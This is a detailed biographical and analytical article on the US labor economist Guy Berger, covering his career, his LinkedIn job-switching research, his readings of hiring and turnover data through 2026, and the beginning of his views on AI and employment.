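# Guy Berger, labor economist: career, research and views on AI and work

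## Education, career and current work

Guy Berger is an American macroeconomist who studies hiring, quits and job losses in the US labor market, and how they move with the rest of the economy. He was principal economist at LinkedIn from 2015 to 2023 and now writes *MacroMostly*, a newsletter on US employment data. He is not the Guy Berger who worked at UNESCO.

People are interested in Berger's views on AI and jobs mostly because of his long experience measuring the labor market. If AI is taking work away from people, the effect should appear somewhere in hiring, quits, layoffs or unemployment. Berger has followed those figures for more than a decade, first through the career histories of LinkedIn members and later through official statistics and business surveys. Jeff deGraaf (2024), a former colleague at Bank of America, called him his "go-to resource" on the labor market in *RenMac Legends*.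 DeGraaf was introducing a friend on a podcast, so his praise is weak evidence, but newspapers and broadcasters have also regularly asked Berger for comment. Berger is an economist by training and an informed outsider on AI itself.

### From Yale to LinkedIn

Berger took a BA in economics and mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, and a doctorate in economics at Yale. He then worked as an economist at the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget estimates and economic forecasts for Congress, at Bank of America, and at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). The Org, a website that publishes companies' organization charts, gives no dates for these three jobs but appears to list them latest first, which would put the Budget Office first. Its *Guy Berger* page is also the source for the San Diego degree, the Budget Office job and the months in which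 he started and left his later posts. The *Guy Berger* pages of the Burning Glass Institute and Homebase mention the Yale doctorate and the two banks but none of these details. Those two biographies share much of their wording, so they probably count as one source.

Economists at investment banks forecast the economy for people who trade on those forecasts. Michelle Meyer, for example, headed US economics at Bank of America's research arm. According to Fast Company's *Michelle Meyer* page, she gave the bank's sales force and traders quick readings of new economic data and of announcements from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and was responsible for the firm's forecasts of economic growth, inflation and Fed policy. The monthly employment report matters a great deal in such a job because a surprise in it can change what investors expect the Fed to do with interest rates. Berger now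 follows the same routine, publishing a prediction before each report and a review afterwards.

Berger joined LinkedIn in August 2015 and left in October 2023. According to The Org, he led a team that produced economic reports and models, advised senior management on how the wider economy would affect the company, and dealt with clients and the press. Knowledge at Wharton introduced him as head of macroeconomics and principal economist. He belonged to the team of researchers who use LinkedIn's data on members, jobs, employers and skills; LinkedIn calls both the team and the data Economic Graph. In a speaker's note on San José State University's *Guy Berger* page, he said the job appealed to him because he could find patterns "that often can't be found or measured elsewhere," such as skills gaps and the economic character of individual cities. His study of how often people switch jobs dates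 from this period.

Berger's job at LinkedIn also led to his first public role in the debate about technology and work. In October 2018, Governor Phil Murphy of New Jersey set up a Future of Work Task Force by executive order to determine how technology would affect the state's workers. The New Jersey State Future of Work Task Force's *Task Force Members* page lists Berger among Murphy's 22 appointees, including the chair. Several came from trade unions, among them the Teamsters and the state AFL-CIO. The Org dates his service from September 2019 to December 2021, and here an official record supports it. The task force's *Roadmap and Recommendations* (2022) includes Berger among the original members and dates the group's four full meetings between September 2019 and September 2021.

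The task force asked more than 4,000 workers about technology's effect on their jobs and surveyed more than 1,400 industry representatives. It grouped AI with big data and machine learning as one of the forces changing work, and expected the new technologies to create some jobs, replace others and transform all of them. It recommended lifelong learning accounts for every New Jersey resident, with public money for low-wage workers, and a campaign to teach employers about the risk of discrimination in hiring algorithms. A large committee reached these conclusions, so they may not reflect Berger's own opinions.

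### The Burning Glass Institute and after

In January 2024 Berger became director of economic research at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies work, skills and careers. The Institute looks for large new datasets that can show what employers want and how workers advance, and it works with colleges, employers and policymakers to test solutions. It explains its purpose partly by claiming that 30% of the skills in the average job have changed over the past decade.

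The Burning Glass Institute listed Berger in its leadership alongside its president, Matt Sigelman, and its chief economist, Gad Levanon. He focused on the broad economy and did much of that work in public. In an interview the Institute posted as *BGI's Guy Berger on CBS News with John Dickerson*, he assessed a labor market in which unemployment was low while some large companies were laying people off and ordering others back to the office. His more technical conversation with deGraaf in July 2024 covered the gap between the government's two employment surveys, the importance of revisions, and the effect of immigration on the data. The Institute also credits him with new economic indicators and with models that link the economy to business performance, although Homebase, in nearly the same words, says he did that work at LinkedIn.

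Berger, formerly the Institute's director of economic research, is now a senior fellow there, usually a looser affiliation than a staff directorship. Brian Scheid (2026), reporting for the financial data company S&P Global in July, quoted him as a senior fellow. Berger's own biography on Reletter's *Access/Macro* page, from about the same time, lists the fellowship and also describes him as workforce economist in residence at Guild and senior adviser on labor markets at Access/Macro. People still call him the Institute's research director, but that title is out of date and was never quite right, since he directed only economic research.

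Guild, a Denver company, sells employers training and career programs for their staff, including courses and coaching, and names Chipotle, Hilton and Target among its partners. Berger's work there includes its *Workforce Signal* publication, which covered rural labor forces in October 2026. Access/Macro is a small economic research firm whose readers are finance chiefs, bank executives and corporate planners. An individual subscription costs $200 a month or $2,000 a year. The firm's chief executive, Tim Mahedy, was chief of staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and he and Berger hold live discussions of the Fed's decisions. For Homebase, which makes scheduling and payroll software for small businesses, Berger explains the job market to owners. The company also publishes a monthly report on the health of small businesses.

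Berger writes his own newsletter, *MacroMostly*, which he describes as "a data-driven look at US labor markets" and which has more than 4,000 subscribers. Most posts preview or review a government data release. Others are essays on broader subjects, including AI and the risk of political interference with the statistical agencies. He and the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards also discuss each monthly jobs report live.

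Guild, which pays for some of Berger's work, has something to gain if employers expect AI to disrupt their workforces. In announcing a new executive, the company named "AI-driven disruption" among the reasons employers buy training (Guild, 2025). According to Berger's biography, his posts represent his own views. He sets out his evidence most fully in his newsletter, so his claims are easier to check there than in quotations.

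### The measures he works with

Most of Berger's arguments rely on a handful of statistics. The most familiar is the unemployment rate, which comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey of a sample of households. People count as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and are looking for it. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is unemployed.

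The unemployment rate can therefore fall even if no one finds a job, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as part of the labor force. Economists check for this with the participation rate, the share of the working-age population in the labor force. Scheid put it at 61.5% in June 2026, the lowest since early 2021. Berger regularly checks the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which doesn't depend on whether the others are looking for work.

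The headline number of jobs gained or lost comes from a different survey, which asks employers how many people are on their payrolls, and the two surveys can disagree. In November 2026, payrolls shrank by 6,000 while the unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. Berger (2026) told readers in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* not to panic about the payroll figure. One reason is that when the labor force grows slowly, for instance because fewer immigrants arrive, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The payroll estimates are also noisy. The same report cut the estimates for earlier months by 78,000 jobs, far more than November's loss.

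Payroll growth is also a net figure, and it hides an enormous amount of movement. To see that movement Berger uses the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, or JOLTS, a monthly government survey of employers. It counts job openings and hires, and it splits departures into quits, where the worker chooses to go, and layoffs, a category that also takes in firings. A small remainder covers retirements, deaths and transfers. The change in employment over a month is then

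$$\Delta E = H - Q - L - O$$

where $H$ is hires, $Q$ quits, $L$ layoffs and $O$ the remainder. Divide each by total employment and the results are the hires rate, the quits rate and the layoffs rate.

In May 2026 the hires rate was 3.3% of employment, which means roughly five million people started a job that month. Payrolls grew by an average of only 92,000 a month in that half-year. The quits rate averaged 1.9% from January to May. Economists often read quits as a sign of confidence, because people rarely leave a job unless they have another or expect to find one soon.

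The equation also shows that an employer can shrink its staff either by laying people off or by not replacing those who leave. Layoffs hurt workers who have jobs, while a hiring freeze hurts those who need one. Berger argued in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both* (2026) that American employers had mostly chosen the freeze, which hurt the young because fewer of them already had jobs. This pattern, which he calls "low hire, low fire," also explains why the unemployment rate alone can mislead. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Scheid that before the pandemic a hires rate of 3.3% usually went with unemployment of about 8.2%. In June 2026 unemployment was 4.2%.

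JOLTS data come out late. The September 2026 figures were due on November 3, three days before the October jobs report. Berger watches unemployment insurance claims for more current data, since they are published weekly and count actual applications instead of relying on a survey sample. Initial claims count people applying for the first time after losing a job, so they track layoffs. Continuing claims count people still drawing benefits, so they also depend on how quickly people find new work.

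In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, Berger (2026) reported initial unemployment claims of 194,000, which he considered very low, and continuing claims of 1.728 million, the highest since late August. He thought the continuing claims figure was probably noise. Continuing claims also fall when people use up their benefits without finding a job, so Berger looks at the exhaustion rate, which tracks how many recipients do so. That rate had been drifting down. Graduates who have never held a job generally cannot claim benefits, so a freeze on entry-level hiring could become quite advanced before it showed up in claims data.

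Berger makes predictions and reports how they turn out. At the start of 2026, when the unemployment rate was about 4.375%, he expected it to rise to 4.575% by September. It instead fell by about the same amount, to 4.175%, as he acknowledged in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (September)* (2026).

His shorter-range forecast for September was wrong as well. The weekly and private data looked strong, and he predicted that payrolls would grow by about 100,000 or slightly fewer and that unemployment would fall slightly. Payrolls grew by 29,000 and unemployment edged up. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Preview (October)*, wrote "I was wrong" and forecast another strong month, partly because he thought the official data had some catching up to do. Unemployment fell from 4.18% to 4.14% in October, though a change that small in a household survey can't be reliably distinguished from chance. On December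 4 he predicted that unemployment would keep falling, with little growth in employment, into at least early 2027.

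## What LinkedIn career histories showed about job switching

The government's monthly turnover totals show how many people started a job, but not how many of them had also changed employers the year before or had come from another industry. LinkedIn profiles can show this because members list their jobs one after another. In 2016 Berger used them to check whether young graduates changed employers more often than earlier graduates had.

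### What a profile contains

LinkedIn reported having more than 400 million workers as members, in over 200 countries and territories (World Economic Forum, *Does your job title matter anymore?*, 2016). Members list their education, skills, and past and present jobs. By mid-2017, more than 138 million US workers had profiles (Ausick, *May New Hiring Rate Strongest in 23 Months*, 2017).

People describe the same work in different ways, so LinkedIn has to standardize job titles before anyone can count them. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that the company sorts titles into about 15,000 occupations and then into about 3,600 broader jobs that ignore seniority. For example, junior and senior software engineers are grouped together. Those numbers date from about 2023, and the system may have been cruder in 2016.

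The nearest official equivalent is a set of job tenure questions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adds every second January to the CPS, which samples about 60,000 households. Respondents say how long they have been with their current employer, so someone in a fifth job since college and someone who has just left a first job after five years could both answer "three months."

Young (2017) noted in *How Many Times Will People Change Jobs?* that baby boomers in a long-running official study by the BLS held an average of 11.7 jobs between the ages of 18 and 48. That study covers a single generation, whereas LinkedIn's data cover graduates of many different years, in numbers large enough to compare industries.

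### The 2016 study of graduates

LinkedIn published the study in April 2016. Berger analyzed the profiles of about 3 million US college graduates, grouped them by when they finished college, and compared the groups at the same stage of their careers. This was a sensible design because young people change jobs more than older people do, so comparing 25-year-olds with 50-year-olds in the same year would mostly have measured the effect of age.

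People who graduated between 1986 and 1990 worked for an average of about 1.6 companies in their first five years after college, and those who graduated between 2006 and 2010 averaged 2.85. LinkedIn's own post, as quoted in WOBM's *Why do millennials keep leaving their jobs?*, described the figures as "the number of companies people worked for," so a promotion adds nothing and a person who stayed with one company for all five years counts as 1. Quartz's *Millennials really are the best at hopping from job to job* instead treated the figures as the number of times people had switched, while Giang, in *Why Women Job Hop More Than Men*, wrote of jobs held.

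The increase is

$$\frac{2.85 - 1.6}{1.6} \approx 0.78$$

or about 78%. LinkedIn's post said the number had nearly doubled, which is generous, since a true doubling would have taken it to 3.2. For someone employed throughout the five years, the change would mean staying with each company for an average of about 21 months instead of 37.

The number of moves rose faster than the number of employers. A person who has worked for two companies has moved once, so the number of moves is roughly the number of employers minus one. By that estimate, the average roughly tripled, from 0.6 moves to 1.85. Quartz's wording therefore overstated how often the younger graduates had switched and understated how much switching had increased.

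| Average number of employers in the first five years | Graduated 1986–1990 | Graduated 2006–2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | about 1.6 | 2.85 | 78% |
| Women | 1.64 | 3 | 83% |
| Men | 1.57 | 2.71 | 73% |

A second set of figures, for the first ten years after college, is less reliable. CNNMoney reported that millennials changed jobs four times in that decade, against about two for the graduates of 1986 to 1990. But when the study came out, even people who had graduated in 2006 were only just reaching their tenth year. Money Talks News' *Is Frequent Job-Hopping the New Norm for College Grads?* pointed out that the 2006 to 2010 group had no ten-year figure yet, and CNNMoney wrote only that this group was on track to pass four. If LinkedIn counted employers here too, the "four job changes" were four employers, which means about three changes.

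Among the younger graduates, turnover was highest in media and entertainment, followed by professional services and then government, education and nonprofits. It was lowest in oil and energy, manufacturing, and the aerospace, car and transport industries. JOLTS can't measure moves between industries, but recent graduates were more likely than earlier ones to make them, according to Fairygodboss, a careers site for women.

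Women had more employers than men in both groups, and the gap grew from 0.07 to 0.29. Fairygodboss reports that LinkedIn did not consider the differences statistically significant. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 0.29 in a sample of 3 million, so the remark may refer to the smaller gaps among earlier graduates. Berger told Giang that more women worked in the industries with the highest turnover. He doubted that family responsibilities explained the gap, since few people that soon out of college have children. He also said the question needed more research, and he told Quartz he wanted to survey workers about their motives.

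### How far the comparison holds

In a post quoted by Money Talks News, LinkedIn wrote that millennials were job-hopping more than previous generations and added, "Case closed." The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. The increase among graduates is probably real, but its measured size depends heavily on who joins LinkedIn and what they choose to list.

The older graduates' profiles are the main problem. LinkedIn opened in 2003, so people who had left college by 1990 were listing their first jobs at least 13 years later. Many would have left out a short early job that no longer helped their careers. Younger members could add each job as they started it. If one early employer were missing for every four older graduates, their true average would be 1.85 employers, and the increase would shrink from 78% to 54%. The increase would disappear only if the older graduates had omitted an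 average of 1.25 employers each, which seems unlikely.

A different bias could work in the opposite direction, because someone who has spent 25 years at one company has little reason to keep a LinkedIn profile. If such people are missing from the older group, its real average was lower than 1.6 and the increase was larger. No one can work out the net effect from the published averages.

The two groups also entered very different job markets. Berger told Quartz that the younger graduates had faced "probably the worst job market since the Great Depression," which may have pushed some of them into short-term jobs they would otherwise have refused. He also told CNNMoney that job hopping had been rising since the 1990s, in which case the recession can't fully explain it. Berger suggested other causes, including employers who replaced staff faster and young people who wanted to try several things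 before settling, but the study tested none of these.

Berger told CNNMoney that a college degree "used to slot you into a 40-year career." That claim went beyond his data, which covered at most people's first ten years after college. Even the oldest graduates in the study had left college only 30 years earlier.

Berger qualified the finding a year later, telling Young in 2017 that job hopping hadn't begun with millennials and that people exaggerated when they assumed it would continue at the same pace. He said millennials were at the age when people change jobs most, and many would settle down as earlier generations had. He also said the growth of contract work made comparisons over time harder. But he still thought turnover among millennials was accelerating, especially in certain industries.

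Broader data did not show a general rise in job switching. Doug Weber, an economist at Temple University, told Young that Americans' rate of job switching had fallen over the previous 10 to 15 years. Judith Scott-Clayton of Columbia University's Teachers College said that current generations clearly did switch more than those of the distant past. Both could be right, and neither directly contradicts Berger's result. His study compared graduates' early careers two decades apart, while Weber was describing workers of all ages and education levels since the early 2000s.

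Tenure figures make it unlikely that young people kept staying for less time with each employer. According to *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years*, an article from Oregon's state employment agency, the median worker aged 25 to 34 had been with the same employer for 2.8 years in 2020 and 2022 and 2.7 years in 2024. The article found very little change in any age group over the past decade. That decade began after the graduates of 2006 to 2010 had started work, so the figures don't test Berger's comparison with the 1980s, but they do count against extending his trend into the future. Median tenure for workers of all ages rose from 3.9 years in January 2024 to 4.1 in January 2026, the first increase since 2012, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026).

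### The Workforce Report and its hiring rate

The graduate study looked back over decades, but LinkedIn also used its profiles to follow the labor market month by month. Its Workforce Report covered the United States and 20 large metropolitan areas. FreightWaves' *LinkedIn data shows strong hiring in transportation, highlights regional movements* describes the three measures the report contained in 2018: the hiring rate; the skills gap, which compared the skills employers asked for in job postings with those local members listed; and migration, which LinkedIn measured from changes in members' stated locations. Wichita, Kansas, for example, had lost 280 of every 10,000 members in a year.

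LinkedIn calculated the hiring rate as

$$\text{hiring rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{members who added a new employer in the month the job began}}{\text{all members in the country}}$$

LinkedIn then compared each month's hiring rate with the monthly average for 2015 and 2016. The level of this rate means little and isn't comparable with the JOLTS hires rate. The count leaves out new hires who wait two months to update their profiles, and the denominator includes members who have no job or have forgotten their account. Changes in the rate are more informative. In August 2018, for instance, it was 2.9% higher than a year earlier overall and 13.3% higher in transportation and logistics.

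The hiring rate's great advantage is speed, which mattered most at the start of the pandemic. Kapoor (2020), in *Finance, tech firms on hiring spree amid coronavirus turmoil*, reported for Reuters that hiring in China was down 50% from a year earlier in mid-February, but only 3% by the week ending April 24. In Italy and France, hiring was down by around 70%. Official figures usually took several weeks to appear, so at first there was nothing to check these numbers against. Berger told Kapoor that the data were "directionally correct" about a huge decline in hiring, and he thought it was slightly too early to call China's improvement a firm recovery.

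Later work in Germany supports that modest claim. *LinkedIn Hiring Rate*, from the German federal statistics office, Destatis, compared LinkedIn's rate with social insurance records, which include every new job subject to contributions but arrive about six months late. Monthly changes in the two series had a correlation of 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. Both series rise and fall with the seasons, which may explain part of the correlation. LinkedIn's rate also grew much faster over the years than actual hiring, possibly because its users change jobs more often than the average worker. It matched the records best in information and communication and comparatively poorly in construction, mining and education.

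The European Central Bank used LinkedIn's hiring rate to estimate unemployment before the official figures came out. In *High-frequency data developments in the euro area labour market*, Benatti, Botelho and colleagues (2020) first measured how closely the hiring rate had followed the job-finding rate, the pace at which unemployed people find work. Across the five largest euro countries, a 10% fall in the hiring rate went with a fall of roughly 4% to 6% in the job-finding rate. The link was much weaker in Germany than in Spain. They warned that the data came mostly from white-collar jobs. They also had to assume how many people were losing work, because the hiring rate counts only people who start jobs. The hiring rate is therefore well suited to detecting a hiring freeze, at least in office work, but can't detect a wave of layoffs.

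Berger's part in these indicators is only partly documented. Neither The Org nor Homebase mentions the hiring rate in describing his work at LinkedIn. He probably did not invent it, because LinkedIn's economists, quoted in Money (2021), said the company had tracked hiring rates since early 2015, some months before he joined. Publicly, he interpreted and defended the figures.

He did the same for LinkedIn's lists of fast-growing jobs, which included some of his earliest public work on AI. Berger and Cianciolo (2017) reported in *The 3 Fastest-Growing Jobs Right Now, According to LinkedIn* that the number of machine learning engineers had grown by 980% in five years. But the United States had only a little over 1,600 openings for them. New job titles start from almost nothing, so their growth rates look very high even when few people hold them.

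In 2019 the fastest-growing job title was AI specialist, with hiring up 74% a year over four years, or about ninefold in total. Vanian (2019) noted in *This Year's Hottest Job Involves Artificial Intelligence* that LinkedIn didn't disclose how many jobs that was. Vanian also suspected that some people were adding AI to their titles to benefit from the boom. Berger argued that the list was reliable because the previous year's leader, blockchain developer, had dropped off it once the excitement faded. That shows that the data respond to fashions in hiring, but not whether AI specialists were doing new work or existing work under a new title.

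All of this predates ChatGPT, and no known LinkedIn report on generative AI lists Berger as an author.

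## What official statistics and surveys showed about low hiring

LinkedIn's figures counted people starting jobs but not people losing them. JOLTS counts both, and by late 2024 it showed that American employers were hiring and laying off unusually few people. Simonsen (2024) interviewed Berger about this pattern for a housing market podcast, in *"The Great Stay" Economy with Guy Berger*.

### The Great Stay

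The Great Stay is another name for the "low hire, low fire" labor market, in which most workers stay where they are. Simonsen, who founded the housing data firm Altos Research, said he didn't know whether he or Berger had used the name first. Simonsen saw a parallel with homeowners who wouldn't give up their cheap mortgages. Berger agreed that the two patterns looked alike but hadn't thought much about whether they had the same cause.

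Berger thought the labor market was good but not great. Unemployment was low and rising very slowly, and layoffs were rarer than in 2017 or 2018. But hiring was about as weak as in 2012 or 2013, which people at the time considered bad years, and this mostly hurt people looking for work.

The JOLTS figures support his comparison. Angry Bear's *It's harder to find work and that is unacceptable* (2024) put the hires rate for August 2024 at 3.3%, comparable to the rate in 2013, when unemployment was above 7%. Marketplace's *In this labor market, hang on to your job* (2026) still placed hiring at about its 2012 and 2013 level.

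An equal hires rate doesn't mean that finding work was equally hard, though, because far fewer people were unemployed in 2024. If $h$ is the hires rate and $u$ the unemployment rate, then

$$\text{hires per unemployed person} \approx \frac{h(1-u)}{u}$$

When monthly hires equal 3.3% of employment, there are about 0.44 hires a month for each unemployed person if unemployment is 7%, and 0.75 if it is 4.2%, roughly the unemployment rate in late 2024. Many hires go to people who already have jobs, so this ratio doesn't measure an unemployed person's chance of finding work. Still, unemployed people probably found work considerably more easily in 2024 than in 2013.

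### Why hiring fell without a wave of layoffs

Berger traced the Great Stay mainly to a change in how employers managed staffing. Many had laid people off at the start of the pandemic and then struggled to rehire when demand returned, partly because new recruits soon left for other jobs. When growth slowed, these employers kept the workers they had and cut hiring instead, which economists call labor hoarding. Berger noticed that few employers complained of having far too many or far too few workers, so they could keep hoarding labor for a long time. He also thought the practice might be a management fad.

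By May 2026, Berger was less sure of the cause, writing that the reason for so few layoffs was "not entirely clear." One possibility was bad memories of the pandemic. Another was that, without a recession, employers could wait for people to leave. The difference would matter in a downturn, because employers who had only been waiting would have more reason to start layoffs.

Fewer quits also reduced hiring through what Berger called the chain of vacancies. Suppose an accountant quits to look after a parent. Her firm hires a replacement from a second firm, which recruits from a third, which hires an unemployed person. One quit has led to three hires. If the first firm had hired the unemployed person directly, there would have been only one hire. Total employment is the same either way, because one person has stopped working and one has started.

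A simple formula extends the example. If employers fill a share $r$ of their vacancies, and a share $p$ of the people they hire leave another job, the average number of hires that follow one quit is

$$N = \frac{r}{1-rp}$$

If employers fill every vacancy and two-thirds of recruits come from other jobs, $N$ is 3. If only one-third come from other jobs, $N$ falls to 1.5. If the share stays at two-thirds but employers leave a fifth of vacancies empty, $N$ falls to about 1.7. Berger described the chain but did not put numbers on it.

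The example also qualifies his point about who low hiring hurts. In both versions exactly one person without a job finds work, so shorter chains mostly hurt employed people who want to change jobs. Unemployed people are hurt when employers leave vacancies unfilled. The hires rate can't separate these two effects.

Berger considered immigration, ageing and interest rates smaller factors in low hiring. The immigration boom after the pandemic let employers fill more jobs with people who weren't already working, which shortened the chains of job moves. Older people change jobs less often, so an ageing workforce lowers turnover over the decades. Simonsen suggested that higher borrowing costs had made expansion more expensive from early 2022. Berger was more concerned with what the Fed would do next. He expected it to resist any strong pickup in the labor market until it was confident about inflation,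 which might take a few years.

Ageing is too gradual to explain much of the decline in hiring, which Berger says began in early 2022 and had left hiring unusually low by late 2023. A more recent slowdown in labor force growth provides a rough test of whether immigration explains it. The labor force grew by 337,000 in the year to November 2026, compared with more than a million the year before, according to an experimental official series that Berger prefers. With fewer new workers available, employers should have recruited more from one another and lengthened the chains. But hiring barely rose, so immigration probably accounts for little of the decline unless something else was holding hiring down at the same time.

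In *JOLTS Preview (September)*, Berger (2026) estimated how much of the weakness in hiring the business cycle could explain. He compared the actual hires rate with the rate he would expect at the current level of unemployment. The cycle accounted for only 0.1 percentage points of the decline since spring 2023, leaving 0.4 to 0.5 points unexplained, or roughly 600,000 to 800,000 hires a month. He avoids calling this remainder structural because it is a residual that could include the effects of labor hoarding, ageing and AI.

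### His forecast for 2025

Berger told Simonsen that hiring would stabilize in the first half of 2025, and that unemployment would therefore stop rising and might fall a little. He said hiring and quits might also pick up. He based this partly on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which firms' hiring plans for the next six months were slightly stronger than a year earlier, and partly on tighter immigration policy and possible tax cuts. But the survey only went back to 2023, and he warned that the stronger plans might be a passing reaction to the election.

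Berger was right about hiring. Looking back in November 2026, he wrote that the hires rate had stabilized about two years earlier. But he was wrong about unemployment, which rose from around 4% at the start of 2025 to a peak of about 4.5% that November. Payrolls shrank by an average of 8,000 a month in the second half of 2025. Quits didn't recover either. In June 2026, MacroMostly's *JOLTS Recap (June)* still described them as almost flat over the previous 18 months.

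Unemployment rose despite stable hiring, contrary to what had been assumed. Berger's later distinction between hiring and job finding helps explain why. The hires rate measures hiring relative to the number of people who have jobs, while the job-finding rate depends on how many people want one. Hiring stayed about the same in 2025, but more people were competing for each opening, so each had a worse chance of finding work.

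Berger had also doubted that the new administration could lay off many federal workers by executive action, though he said he was no expert on politics. His view was too optimistic. Berger (2026) recalled in *JOLTS Preview (October)* that by October 2025 the economy was dealing with a government shutdown and layoffs caused by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting program.

Berger had also started from misleading data. Sahm reports in *A Year With No Jobs—But No Recession* that the annual correction of payroll figures against fuller records cut the total for March 2025 by 898,000 jobs. Some of that overcount dated from before the forecast, when the labor market was weaker than it looked. Petrosky-Nadeau (2026) explained in *Slow Job Growth in a Strong Economy* that unemployment rose only modestly, even as job growth nearly stopped, because the supply of workers was slowing along with demand.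 Berger had expected slower immigration to have that kind of effect, but it only softened the rise in unemployment.

### The recovery of 2026

Unemployment fell in 2026, although Berger had expected it to rise. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Preview (November)*, placed October's rate close to his 80th percentile scenario, which means he had given an outcome at least that good about a one-in-five chance. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (October)*, called his forecasting record "abysmal," which is too harsh if it refers to this forecast alone. He was too optimistic about 2025 and too pessimistic about 2026, so the errors don't suggest a constant bias.

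The improvement was small. In *JOLTS Recap (September)*, Berger (2026) gave these figures:

| Share of employment | September 2025 | September 2026 | Change, first nine months of 2026 against second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 3.3% | 3.4% | up 1.7% |
| Quits | 1.9% | 2.1% | up 1.6% |
| Layoffs | 1.1% | 1.0% | down 2.3% |

Changes this small are sensitive to a single month's data. Berger's estimate of the rise in hiring relative to the second half of 2025 was 1.0% after the May figures, 1.6% after June, 1.1% after August and 1.7% after September. He would normally have dismissed such a tiny shift, but he believed in the improvement because many other data sources had improved slightly at the same time, according to MacroMostly's *JOLTS Recap (May)* (2026). Fang's review for the Atlanta Fed, *Beyond Health Care* (2026), also found a modest but broad-based improvement.

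Berger informally credited rising stock prices with encouraging companies to hire and consumers to spend. He saw limited room for hiring to recover further, expecting the hires rate to rise by only another 0.10 percentage points even if unemployment returned to its 2023 low of 3.4%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) reported that hires fell by 104,000 to 5.365 million in the October figures, while the hires rate held at 3.4%. Job openings reached their highest level since May 2024, but Berger has long given them less weight than hires and departures.

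Berger found job-finding rates more encouraging. In the spring, they were still falling even though hiring had begun to improve, and he predicted that they would start rising if the recovery continued. By November there were tentative signs that they were rising, as fewer people competed for slightly more jobs. Berger admitted that he had been nervous about that prediction.

### How he separates noise from change

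Between the monthly reports, Berger follows unemployment claims, job postings on Indeed, employment data from the payroll company ADP, a Morning Consult unemployment index and employers' stated headcount plans. He appears to weigh them by judgment rather than with a formula. He gives more weight to several sources moving together than to a large movement in one, and when two sources diverge, he usually expects them to converge again.

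After weak data from June to August 2026, Berger thought the recovery was fading, and August's gain of 162,000 jobs only partly changed his mind. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026), he then reported that initial jobless claims had been below 200,000 for two weeks running and that continuing claims were falling again. Job postings on Indeed were above their year-earlier level for the first time in almost four years. In *BLS Jobs Report Preview (September)* (Berger, 2026), he acknowledged his earlier pessimism and forecast a good month.

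September's jobs report disappointed Berger. In October, official payrolls grew by 165,000, even though initial claims, while still very low, had stopped improving and ADP's job growth had slowed. Berger concluded that the official figures had been catching up with September's strong weekly data. He then predicted that within a month or two payroll growth would slow and the household survey would show a larger improvement, and both happened in November. Almost any mismatch can be explained afterward as a lag, so this success counts mainly because he made the prediction before the November data came out.

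Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) was less optimistic about November. It acknowledged that revisions could easily erase one bad payroll number, since the average revision between the first and third estimates in 2025 was 53,000. But it also showed private-sector job growth slowing in both the official and ADP series. Berger was less worried because the labor force was growing so slowly that an average of 47,000 new jobs a month over three months had been enough to lower unemployment. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs gives his view some support. It rose from about 80.4% in August to 80.7% in November, though almost all of the increase came in a single month.

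Some apparent changes in the figures come from how the agencies calculate them. For example, commentators noticed that the figures showed the labor force shrinking by a million in a year. Berger pointed out that the BLS adopts new population estimates each January without revising earlier months, which creates artificial jumps. The experimental series, which removes these jumps, showed growth of 337,000.

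He also warned against reading too much into the median length of unemployment, which reached a five-year high of 12.2 weeks in November. Almost all of the past year's decline in unemployment was among people out of work for 14 weeks or less. When there are fewer of them, the median rises even if nobody's search has become harder. This explanation is sound, but it also means the recovery had done little to reduce long-term unemployment.

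### Warnings about the statistical agencies

Berger's method depends on official data being reported honestly, and he has warned of a growing risk that politicians will tamper with it. In September 2026 he wrote that things were "slowly getting worse," and a month later he dropped the word "slowly."

Others shared the concern. Brookings' *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* (2026) described political and technical threats to statistical agencies whose budgets had been falling. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025. EconoFact's *The Cost of Politicizing Economic Statistics* cites an estimate that the firing reduced output by almost $20 billion and employment by more than 30,000 jobs. Two of the economists who made that estimate, one a former BLS commissioner, also stressed that the numbers would be hard to rig. The newsletter Platypus Economics argued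 that suppression was the greater worry because new rules would let the White House block unwelcome figures, but it did not accuse the government of falsifying any.

Large revisions are not evidence of tampering. Sahm attributed the 2025 revisions to the difficulty of measuring a fast-changing economy in real time. If someone did manipulate the official figures, Berger could partly check them against his private sources, though MacroMostly notes that Indeed's postings probably don't come from a representative sample of employers. These sources might expose a crude falsification, but they would be little help in detecting a distortion as small as the 0.03 percentage points that Berger thinks the 2026 recovery had added to the hires rate.

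## His views on AI and employment, and the evidence for them

Official statistics count hires and layoffs, but not how many of them had anything to do with AI. On that question Berger relies more on his own judgment. In his December 2024 interview with Simonsen, he called himself "mildly bullish" on AI. He expected it to raise productivity growth moderately for a few decades, and jobs to look meaningfully different by the end of that time. But he didn't rank AI with fire or antibiotics, and he was "deeply skeptical" that it would leave nobody working. He thought much new technology would simply make up for a smaller and older workforce.

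He did not expect everyone to benefit. He thought some of the new jobs might be unattractive, people whose work changed might struggle to move, and the gains might go mostly to younger workers. Berger was then directing economic research at the Burning Glass Institute and mentioned AI among the subjects it studied. He cited none of its reports for these opinions, so the Institute's findings on AI aren't necessarily his.

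### Why customers might still pay for people

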